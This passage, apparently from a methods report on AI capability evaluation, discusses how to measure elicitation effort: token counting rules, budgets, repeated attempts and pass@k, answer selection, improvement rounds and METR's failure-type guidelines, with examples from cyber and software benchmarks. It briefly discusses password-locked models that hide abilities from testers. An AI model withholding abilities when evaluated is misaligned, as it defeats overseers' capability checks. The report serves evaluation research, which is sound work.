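A more direct check is to calibrate the team on a reference model. The team spends its usual number of hours on an older model whose highest known score on some test is public, and reports what share of that score it reached. If it reaches only half the score outsiders got with the same model, the model's limits don't explain the gap.

A high share of the best known score is harder to interpret. On TerminalBench-2, the hand-built scaffold Terminus-KIRA scored 74.7% with Opus 4.6. That is 91% of the highest score Lee and colleagues list, ForgeCode's 81.8%, but they could not reproduce ForgeCode's result from its public code. It is 98% of the next best score, their own 76.4%. In either case, the best known score is only the best found so far. A team could also do well by copying a published scaffold, and what it knows about the old model may not carry over to a new one, as METR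 found with o1-preview.

Testing a team on models with deliberately hidden abilities, like the password-locked ones in *The Elicitation Game*, avoids the problem of not knowing a model's best possible performance, because the experimenters know how well the model performs when unlocked. The test would show whether the team can recover an ability hidden in that particular way, but a new model may fall short in a different way.

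The remaining option is to have a second team work on the same model and report how much it improves the score. Past improvements have been large. Petrov and Volkov cite InterCode-CTF, a computer security benchmark on which GPT-4o's published success rate was up to 40%. A team that included both of them raised it to 92% in five weeks. On the advanced memory corruption tasks in CyberSecEval 2, the Naptime scaffold raised the success rate from 24% to 76%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes reports that outsiders used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

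A large gain shows that the first score was too low, but not that the first team was unskilled. Petrov and Volkov point out that later teams may benefit from accumulated knowledge, extra effort or luck.

If the second team finds nothing more, its failure is stronger evidence the more its methods differed from the first team's. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and each team would have a 60% chance of finding it if it exists. After one team fails, the formula from the first section lowers the 50% to 29%. A second, fully independent failure lowers it to 14%. If the second team repeats the same methods and would fail whenever the first did, it stays at 29%. Google DeepMind's paper similarly recommends separating the people who test safeguards from those who built them, so that they don't share blind spots.

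Open competitions can bring in teams with different methods, but the organisers can't count on the most skilled people taking part. Palisade invited nine start-ups that specialise in AI for offensive security, and none accepted. The team that had spent 500 hours and the participant who matched its performance in 17 hours both came without an invitation.

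## Tokens as a measure of inference compute

People spend most of their time and skill preparing a test. Once the model starts on the tasks, evaluators usually measure effort in tokens, which their software logs automatically. Two teams that both set a token budget of 10 million per attempt can still let their models do very different amounts of work, because they may count different tokens.

### Which tokens to count

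During an attempt, the scaffold calls the model many times. The input tokens of a call are everything the model reads: its instructions, tool results and the history so far. The output tokens are everything it writes, including the reasoning tokens that come before its visible answer. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains that OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output even though users cannot see them. Providers also store recently processed input so that later calls can reuse it, and they report the reused tokens as cached input.

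Cached input can make up most of the total, because the scaffold usually resends the whole history with every call. For example, in a run of 100 calls, the history might grow by 2,000 tokens per call, of which the model writes 1,000 and its tools return 1,000. The first call then has 2,000 tokens of input and the last has 200,000. Together the calls have 10.1 million tokens of input, of which 9.9 million are repeats that the provider can read from its cache. The model writes only 100,000 tokens over the whole run.

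Evaluators could report at least three totals for this run. One uses the weighting from *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could build cheap tools for jobs with millions of items. Each agent had a budget of 5 million tokens, with an output token counted double and a cached input token counted as a tenth.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Total |
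|---|---|---|
| Every token | 200,000 new input + 9,900,000 cached input + 100,000 output | 10.2 million |
| Weighted | 200,000 + (9,900,000 ÷ 10) + (100,000 × 2) | 1.39 million |
| Output only | 100,000 | 0.1 million |

The counting rule also changes when a budget stops the run. If the history kept growing at the same rate, a budget of 5 million tokens would end the run at call 70 if every token counts, at call 205 with the weighting, and at call 5,000 if only output tokens count.

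Evaluators can choose any of these rules in Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. It counts every token by default, but users can switch to output only or write their own formula, according to AISI's *Setting Limits*. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, count cached input in full and argue that this makes little difference to the shape of their results. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the input per call eventually stops growing, and the totals with and without cached tokens then rise in proportion. On a logarithmic scale, the choice of count only moves the curve sideways. The argument works for very long runs of one system, but in the example the full count grows from 4 times the count without cached tokens after 10 calls to 34 times after 100. Even a fixed sideways shift would mislead a reader who compared two teams at the same nominal budget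 if the teams counted tokens differently.

Weighting cached input tokens at a tenth is also disputable as a measure of compute. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Token-as-a-Utility* that, in one typical job, a cached input token still takes 64% as much compute as a new one, because the model attends to it each time it generates a token. Since there are no agreed weights, the most useful report gives new input, cached input and output tokens separately, so readers can calculate whichever total they need.

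Even the separate counts can be added up incorrectly. Strands Agents' *Usage*, a documentation page for a toolkit for building agents, warns that some providers include cached tokens in their input figure and others list them separately. Adding cached tokens to an input figure that already includes them would raise the reported total for the example run from 10.2 million tokens to 20.1 million.

Evaluators also need a rule for counting other models' tokens. A scaffold may call a helper model to summarise the history, and a judge model may grade the answers. It seems reasonable to count a helper's tokens if its work could improve the tested model's answer, and to list a judge's tokens separately if it only grades. Sonthalia and colleagues let agents call their own underlying model while building a tool, and counted those calls towards the agent's budget. Inspect lets evaluators turn off token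 counting for part of a program, so two scaffolds with the same budget could differ in whether the tokens used for summaries count towards it.

A report should state both the token budget and the number of tokens the model used. Of the 60 runs in Sonthalia and colleagues' experiment, 21 reached the budget. In another run, an agent opened a file with millions of items, saw the first 49 lines and mistook them for the whole file. It submitted 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused.

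### Comparing tokens from different models

Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser divides it into tokens, and different model families use different tokenisers. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenisers on eight kinds of text. The most and least compact differed by 100% on numbers and emoji and by about 20–50% on everything else, including essays and code. *OckBench* (2025) found a difference of at most 10%, but it checked only the answers and reasoning of a single model. Agents also read tables, program files and error messages, so the wider range is probably the safer assumption for them. A company can also change its tokeniser between model versions. Anthropic says the tokeniser in Claude Opus 4.7 produces up to 1.35 times as many tokens as the previous one from the same input.

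These differences are small compared with the hundredfold gap between counting every token and counting only output tokens. Model size matters more. When a model reads its input, the arithmetic per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of active parameters, the learned numbers it uses to process each token. A model with ten times as many active parameters therefore does about ten times as much arithmetic on the same text.

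The work needed to generate a token can vary even within one model, because a server usually generates answers for several users at once. For each token, it loads the model's parameters (*W* bytes) and the user's stored history (*K* bytes). If it serves *n* users together, it loads the parameters once for all of them and moves *W* + *nK* bytes per step, compared with *n*(*W* + *K*) bytes for the same number of tokens if it serves them one after another. Aun and colleagues use this to prove that no measure of a single request can add up across requests, ignore what other users are doing and exactly match the actual work at the same time.

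They instead propose a reference unit equal to the work of generating one token with the small model Llama 3.1 8B under fixed conditions. In their simulations, charging customers by this unit reduced the pricing error from a factor of 7.36 to 2.39. But an evaluator would have to know a model's architecture to convert its tokens into this unit, and outside evaluators of closed models usually don't know it.

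Token counts therefore work best for comparing runs of the same model. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit design benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task and GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. The difference in tokens does not mean that the testers tried three times as hard with GLM-5.3.

### How scores change with the budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured how much benchmark scores depend on the token budget. The main experiment ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks: TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro (software), FrontierMath (mathematics), HealthBench (medical advice) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). The team, most of whom work at AISI, also used earlier AISI results from two cyber tests: a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks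 with a budget of 50 million tokens, and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a budget of 100 million. Twelve models took at least one of the seven tests.

In the main experiment, every model used the same ReAct scaffold, which replaced older history with a summary when the total passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended if a judge model found three in a row that meant the same thing. Each model did five runs of every task in each of two feedback conditions. In one, the model got only an acknowledgement after submitting an answer. In the other, called oracle feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, the answer's score), and the run ended once it submitted a fully correct answer.

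The budgets covered the tested model's input, output and reasoning tokens but not the judge's tokens, even though the judge also supplied the oracle feedback on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. That feedback may have helped the model find the answer.

McFadyen and colleagues credited each run with its best answer from the token count at which the model first submitted it, so one set of runs gave a score for every budget up to the maximum. The table compares scores at the budgets that published evaluations usually allow with scores at the maximum, averaged over the six models and both feedback conditions. Where the usual budgets cover a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

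| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Maximum | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

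The FrontierMath result is the least certain, because with 12 tasks a gain of 11.7 points equals between one and two tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it.

Performance on TerminalBench rose by only 1.3 points, mainly because the comparison starts at 7.3 million tokens, close to the maximum budget. All six models were still improving on this benchmark when the budget ran out. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which draws on the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Both figures are correct, but they start from different budgets, so the gain from extra tokens is hard to interpret without knowing the starting budget.

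Most runs did not use their whole budget. Without feedback, 34.5% of TerminalBench runs used all of it, compared with 7.9% on SWE-Bench Pro, 5.8% on FrontierMath, 1.9% on Humanity's Last Exam and none on HealthBench. The remaining runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer. HealthBench's flat result without feedback therefore doesn't show how a model would do if it used the full 10 million tokens on medical reasoning.

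Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. They solved harder tasks and usually solved them more consistently, but they reduced token use less regularly. A small fixed budget can therefore understate the newest models' capabilities the most, which makes progress between models look slower than it is.

### Converting turns and hours into tokens

McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources to find the usual budgets, and 42 of the sources gave no token budget. TerminalBench's rules set a time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. SWE-Bench Pro evaluations set a maximum of between 50 and 250 turns, where a turn is one call to the model.

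McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to tokens using records of their own runs. For each run, they counted the tokens the model had used by the time the published limit would have applied. They averaged these counts over each model's tasks and runs, then took the median across models. The time limits on TerminalBench were equivalent to between 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens, and the turn limits on SWE-Bench Pro to between 473,000 and 16 million.

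On SWE-Bench Pro, five times as many turns meant about 34 times as many tokens. The repeated history probably accounts for much of this increase, since 250 calls in the worked example above would use about 24 times as many tokens as 50. A limit on turns can therefore hide large differences in computation, and multiplying the number of turns by an average number of tokens per turn would give a poor estimate.

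Time limits are harder to convert to tokens because the number of tokens generated also depends on the server. In 15 minutes, a model produces 45,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second and 180,000 at 200 tokens per second. Time spent waiting for a busy server may also count against the limit, so AISI's Inspect has a separate limit on working time, which excludes most waiting.

A conversion of this kind holds only for the models, scaffold and servers that produced the records, and McFadyen and colleagues use theirs only as rough reference points. Their usual budgets for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench are also approximate, because the comparison treats published limits on output tokens as limits on all tokens.

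When two teams limit their runs in different units, readers need a conversion to compare the budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint study in which AISI limited its runs to 50 million tokens and the security company Irregular limited its own to 1,000 turns. Both teams found that newer models made better use of larger budgets, but readers can't tell from the limits alone which team allowed more computation.

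### Time horizons at small and large budgets

The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimated time horizons for its capture-the-flag tasks, using a success rate of 80% instead of METR's 50%. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend AISI fitted to the leading models of the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

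A trend that is 60% steeper shortens the doubling time by three eighths. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Shortening that by three eighths would give about 2.9 months, although AISI fitted the two trends to different periods.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it comes from extending the fitted curve past the longest task in the suite, which takes a person about 12 hours. AISI has also reported that two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens. The suite needs longer tasks to show much of the effect of a larger token budget on models like these.

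A small token budget limits performance on longer tasks first. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve the task with the time it takes a skilled person. Token use grew roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The relationship varies a lot between tasks, and AISI has tested it only on cyber and software tasks.

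### When a larger budget makes no difference

A model that runs out of tokens on a task might have failed even with a larger budget. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this was probably true. Government institutes from the network that became NAAIMES tested two unnamed models on two cyber benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode. One model, Model E, hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. But when the testers doubled the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, its success rate hardly changed from about 10%.

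They also simulated smaller budgets from the same runs, counting a task as solved only if the model solved it within the smaller budget. Both models gained little beyond 1 million tokens. Model E seemed to use its tokens badly. On another part of the exercise, it made the same tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its runs.

Seah and colleagues conclude that the token limit did not cause the failures. This conclusion is slightly stronger than one doubling of the limit can support, because models solved about 8% of AISI's own cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. However, AISI got those results with newer models, and the older models in its study with Irregular gained less from large budgets.

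Model F, by contrast, had a tool for giving up and usually used it to end the run long before the limit, so only 19% of its failures on Cybench hit the limit. A larger budget would therefore have helped little, though an instruction to keep trying might have helped more.

The exercise also shows how easily waste can inflate a token count. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the models had to find other ways to run them. On InterCode, token use rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, and both models solved fewer tasks. Elicitation effort measured in tokens would therefore appear much greater after the tool was removed.

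Removing a limit is the most direct way to find out whether it matters. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had reached their budget and let the agents continue past it. Most of the reruns still did worse than the same model answering the items one at a time. But Claude Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, so in that case the score under the budget had greatly understated what the model could do. An evaluator who can't do such reruns can at least report the share of failed runs that hit the limit and how much the score rose over the last doubling of the budget. The rise in score is better evidence than the share of failed runs, as Model E shows.

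### What a token figure shows about effort

A token figure shows how much text a model could process in an attempt, and sometimes how much it did process. The figure is informative about the chance of finding an ability only if more tokens would have helped. Evaluators can check this by plotting the score against the token budget.

When evaluators credit each run with its best answer so far, extra tokens cannot lower the score, so the score at one budget is a lower bound on what the same setup would score at a larger one. If a model solves 34% of tasks within 5 million tokens and 40% within 10 million, that is good evidence that 40% is not its limit. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. If that pattern continued in this example, the model would reach 46% at 20 million tokens. However, AISI regards predicting high-budget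 results from lower-budget runs as an open question, and the pattern must eventually end because scores cannot exceed 100%.

If the model solved 40% of tasks at both budgets, that would be some evidence that a larger budget would not improve this setup's score much. A different scaffold might still do better. The inference also fails if evaluators grade only the final answer, because a model can replace a good answer with a bad one. McFadyen and colleagues found that this happened often on HealthBench.

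AISI is working on a way to define a "minimum informative budget", which would tell evaluators when they have allowed enough tokens. They would check whether a model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks it can solve, has stopped rising with more computation. This would be clearly better than choosing a round number. But this check alone would have let the testers stop at about 1 million tokens with Model E, even though its repeated commands suggest that the setup needed work. Some tasks may have no such budget. Liu and colleagues gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on open-ended problems such as making programs run faster, and all four were still finding better solutions at the end, though more slowly.

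Token budgets also leave out development effort. An evaluator who tries 50 versions of a scaffold on 20 tasks, with a budget of 2 million tokens per attempt, can use 2 billion tokens before the final test begins, but the reported budget would still be 2 million.

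## Number of attempts, selection and feedback

A token budget limits a single attempt, but most evaluators run each task several times. "Ten attempts per task" can mean that the evaluator averages the results, which makes the score more precise but gives the model no extra chances. It can also mean that the task counts as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds. Only this second use is elicitation, because it gives the model ten chances instead of one.

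AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives enough detail to score its ten attempts separately or pooled. The model completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, in three of the ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed the attack in six of ten. Pooling the attempts would score both versions as "solved", although the newer one succeeded twice as often. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance.

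The choice can also change which model comes first. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) ran eight attempts at each of 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 24.0% and GPT-5.2 averaged 23.0%. But GPT-5.2 solved 40.0% of the tasks at least once, against 36.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash led again on tasks solved all eight times, with 13.4% against 11.0% for GPT-5.2.

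Averaging removes only part of the uncertainty in a score. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate luck within a task from differences between tasks. With *M* tasks and *N* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

(τ² + *v*/*N*) / *M*

where τ² is the variance of the success rates across tasks and *v* is the average variance of a single attempt. In one of their examples, the model succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. For 100 such tasks, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points with one attempt each and 2.9 with ten, and it never falls below 2.6. A team that averages ten attempts uses about ten times as many tokens for that precision, and would overstate its elicitation effort if it counted them all.

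### Pass@k

The usual measure for pooled attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a task succeeds. Evaluators could make exactly *k* attempts and look for a success, but the result would be noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead made a larger number of attempts, *n*, counted the successes, *c*, and used the estimate

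pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* failed attempts. The fraction is therefore the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* all failed. The benchmark score is the average estimate over all tasks.

Suppose 20 attempts at a task gave 2 successes, so the estimated success rate for one attempt is 0.10. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 attempts from the 20, and 8,568 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is about 0.45. Calculating it from the success rate as 1 − (1 − 0.10)^5 gives 0.41, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average.

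The average score alone doesn't determine pass@5 for a whole benchmark. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt, its pass@5 is 41%. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others has the same 10% average, but its pass@5 is only 10%.

A report also has to define an attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the error of counting unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) as attempts in the pass@k formula. With this error, an agent that made one attempt and passed 4 of 10 tests would get a pass@5 of 0.98. Attempts also differ in length, so *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) adds a second number to the measure, the maximum number of rounds of interaction with the environment per attempt. Ten attempts of up to 5 rounds would then have a different label from ten attempts of up to 50.

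The best settings also depend on *k*. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because pooled attempts benefit from variety. A team that tunes its setup for one attempt and then pools a hundred may waste many of them on near-duplicates.

### How far extra attempts go

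Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how the share of tasks solved at least once, which they call coverage, grows with the number of attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Many of the curves roughly fitted the formula

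coverage ≈ exp(*ak*^*b*)

with *a* and *b* fitted to each model and task, though some did not follow it closely.

Brown and colleagues point out that a model which gives every sequence of tokens some probability would solve every task at least once if given unlimited attempts. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is therefore misleading when guessing is easy. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random has a pass@10 of 94%, so it would get about 94% of questions right at least once in ten attempts.

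FrontierMath avoids this problem because its answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions. The research group Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on it 32 times and reported the results in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems with one attempt, 39% with 4, 45% with 16 and 46% with 32. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them.

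A model that fails a problem 132 times may still be able to solve it, since the upper limit on its success rate is about 2%, at 95% confidence. After ten failures, the limit is 26%. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, where a model that gets each step right half the time would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem at least once.

Changing the setup may help more than repeating it. Epoch AI pooled all its runs across models and scaffolds and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. GPT-5's 32 runs added only one problem that no other run had solved, while ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs added 14, probably because it was the only system with web search.

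*Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) gives a way to test for such gains at equal numbers of attempts. It compares the chance that at least one of *k* different agents succeeds, with one attempt each, to the chance that a single agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. The first chance is estimated as 1 minus the product of the agents' failure rates. For example, if two agents always solve opposite halves of a task set and nothing else, two attempts by either agent solve 50% of the tasks, while one attempt by each solves all of them.

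A plateau in pooled attempts is also weak evidence of how later models will perform. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 had a pass@10 of 38% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, and that 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been solved by at least one model in at least one run. GPT-6 Astra later scored 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

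### Who picks the answer

Pass@k assumes that a perfect checker picks the answer. Chen and colleagues showed how much this assumption matters by having a version of Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, write 100 programs for each problem. The model solved 77.5% of the problems when unit tests selected the program, and 44.5% when the program with the highest average log-probability per token was selected. This average measures how probable the text is under the model. With only one program per problem, the model solved 37.7%.

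Voting, which picks the most common answer, stops improving early because it never selects a correct answer that is rare. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct solve mathematics problems and tried voting, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a combination of the two. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest gain with any of these selection methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A team that reported 10,000 attempts with voting would therefore have elicited hardly more than a team that reported 100.

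A wrong program can pass unit tests. Suppose that, of every 100 programs a model writes, 5 are correct and pass, 2 are wrong but pass, and the rest fail. If the model keeps trying until a program passes, that program will be correct 5 times out of 7 (71%), and allowing more attempts won't raise this rate. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models produced such false passes more often. When they applied a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten. They could see the problem only because they graded the programs with a larger set of tests than the one used to select them. An evaluator who uses the same tests to select and grade programs would record every false pass as a success.

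### The same programs under different rules

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured the effect of selection and counted the tokens it used towards the budget. They tested five low-cost models on 350 tasks, fixed before any test run: 60 in mathematics, 100 in programming, 160 involving everyday apps and 30 on a command line. In one arrangement, a model could use up to four times the tokens allowed for a single answer. Three quarters of this budget was for writing three answers, and the rest was for reading them and picking the best.

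They then applied other selection rules to the saved programs from the programming tasks. One rule was to run each program on the example inputs and outputs printed in the problem statement and keep the program that passed the most examples. They graded the final choice with hidden tests. The table shows the totals for the five models and the results for one of them, GLM-5.

| How the program was chosen | Correct, all models (of 500) | Correct, GLM-5 (of 100) | Cost per task, GLM-5 |
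|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 419 | 66 | $0.10 |
| The model picks from three | 376 | 55 | $0.38 |
| The model picks; first non-empty program if it returns none | 437 | 78 | $0.38 |
| Most public examples passed | 453 | 87 | $0.31 |
| Perfect checker | 457 | 88 | not applicable |

The last four rows could all be accurately described as "three attempts per task." When the models chose which attempt to submit, they did worse than with a single attempt, at nearly four times the cost for GLM-5. This was mostly because the selection step often ended without a usable choice, and the testing program then submitted nothing, even when a correct program was available. Submitting the first non-empty program in those cases recovered 61 of the 77 correct answers that separate 376 from 453, and better selection added the other 16.

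Dropping the model's selection step saved 12–49% of the cost, depending on the model, not counting the cost of running the programs on the examples. In mathematics, where there were no examples to run, the models' own choices, with the same kind of fallback, gave 186 correct answers from 292 sets of three, and a vote gave 182. That difference could be due to chance, and the vote saved 12–21% of the cost. Yang and colleagues also tried a vote between two answers. Ties went to the earlier answer, so the second attempt could help only if the first had produced no readable answer. It roughly doubled the cost for almost no elicitation.

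Evaluators often leave out the resources used for selection. Yang and colleagues list seven earlier studies that used a judge, and five of them did not count the judge's resource use in the budget. A usable report of pooled attempts needs the number of attempts, the rule for picking the answer (including what happens when it fails to pick one), any information about correctness that the rule or the model receives, and the resources used for selection.

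### When a correctness signal is realistic

An evaluation can fairly use information about correctness if the users it represents would have that information too. Mathematicians who write proofs in the Lean language have it, because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Programmers often have tests, though these can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same program. Extra attempts at those problems partly give the model more chances to pass by luck. Chen and colleagues note that someone using a model to autocomplete code usually has no tests. In computer security, an attacker can generally see whether a break-in attempt has worked.

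When answers are scored against an answer key, pass@10 shows that the model can produce the right answer, but not that a novice could get it. A person who asks a model for medical advice or a laboratory protocol cannot look up which of ten answers is right, and finding out by experiment might take weeks. If the evaluator also tells the model during an attempt whether its answer is correct, as McFadyen and colleagues did in one of their two conditions, the model can rule out wrong answers. On a four-option question, it would need at most four tries, even if it knew nothing about the subject.

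A model's review of its own work doesn't supply this information. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its progress after every two steps on the app tasks. Cost rose by about half, and the number of tasks solved fell from 78 to 55 of 160.

Pooling also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. Actions in the app and command-line tasks change the environment, so Yang and colleagues had the models draft several plans but carry out only one. AISI's simulated network has no active defenders, and actions that would set off alarms carry no penalty. At three successes in ten, an attacker who could try ten similar networks independently would have a 97% chance of taking over at least one. An attacker with a single target might get only one try before the defenders noticed, so for that attacker 30% is the more relevant figure.

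## Counting rounds of improvement on development and held-out tasks

Extra attempts repeat a setup without changing it. Elicitors usually try to improve the setup between sets of attempts, and they can count this part of their development effort in rounds. In one round, the elicitor changes the setup, runs the new version on development tasks, inspects the results, and keeps or discards the change. The elicitor does not see the held-out tasks during any round.

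### What counts as one round

This definition doesn't specify the size of the change. Changing one word of a prompt and testing it, or spending three weeks rewriting the scaffold before testing it once, both count as one round. An automatic optimiser that tries 5,000 prompts in a night completes 5,000 rounds if each score ends a round, but only one if a round ends only when a person looks at the results.

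It works better to keep separate counts of the variants scored and the times the elicitor or optimiser used results to decide what to do next. Using "round" only for the second count removes most of the ambiguity.

| Work | Variants scored | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Change one word of a prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrite the scaffold over three weeks | 1 | 1 |
| Write 5,000 prompts in advance, score them all, keep the best | 5,000 | 1 |
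| Let an optimiser write 50 batches of 100 prompts, each based on earlier scores | 5,000 | 50 |

The first two rows still look identical, so a report has to describe the changes as well as count them.

Rounds also differ in how many evaluations they require. Most automatic searches for better scaffolds score every candidate on all the development tasks. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) instead uses a changing subset. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, it matched the full search with 20% of the evaluations and cut the search cost by 67–80%. Two teams could therefore both report 30 rounds even if one did five times as many runs as the other.

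The inspection step matters at least as much. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) had an AI agent adapt scaffolds to small models, and found that more rounds helped only when the agent could propose good changes. The agent did better with detailed evidence of failures than with heavily summarised transcripts. Without a log of its earlier edits, it tended to rediscover similar fixes, so 30 rounds might include only ten distinct ideas.

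NAAIMES, the international network of government evaluators, asks for a log of what changed in each iteration, why, and what effect it had. The log also shows when the score last rose. If that was in round 6 of 20, the team has some reason to think it has exhausted its approach, but if it was in round 20, the team probably stopped too soon.

### METR's guidelines and the counting of failure types

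METR's elicitation guidelines of March 2024 measure progress by the types of failure a team has dealt with. Under the guidelines, evaluators first do some basic elicitation, including fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools. They then read the failed runs and sort the failures. NAAIMES still refers evaluators of AI agents to a companion protocol from METR.

| Type of failure | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
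|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix exists that would work on almost any task | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix or patch every one | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix exists | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Make a good-faith effort to fix it | Leave it |
| Trade-off: a fix that is easy here may do harm on other tasks | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a reasonable fix, or decide to patch such failures everywhere | Patch it if that was the decision, otherwise leave it |

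The team stops work on the development set when it has dealt with every spurious failure and addressed all the major types of failure. It may also stop after addressing the five most important causes if new types keep emerging. A serious attempt counts as addressing a failure even if it doesn't succeed.

By this measure, a team that removes five causes of failure in 20 hours has done as much elicitation as a team that removes the same five in 200. But each team decides what counts as one cause, and "tool errors" could be one cause or six. Reporting the share of failures that the causes account for would help. Five causes that account for 34 of 40 failed runs are a much better stopping point than five that account for 12.

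Repairs on the test set raise a different problem, because the evaluator decides which failures to excuse. If a model succeeds in 52 of 100 runs and the evaluator counts 12 spurious failures as successes, the score becomes 64%, although the model might have failed some of those tasks later for another reason. The guidelines suggest that a third party read the runs counted as failures. The third party could then find spurious failures the evaluator missed, but not failures the evaluator wrongly excused, so it seems sensible to report the score with and without the repairs.

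METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used this method for a full evaluation. OpenAI's *o1 system card* reports that many potentially fixable failures remained in METR's work on o1-preview later that year, so that work would not have met the stopping rule. Those failures are better evidence of how complete the elicitation was than the few days METR spent on it.

### How choosing the best variant inflates its score

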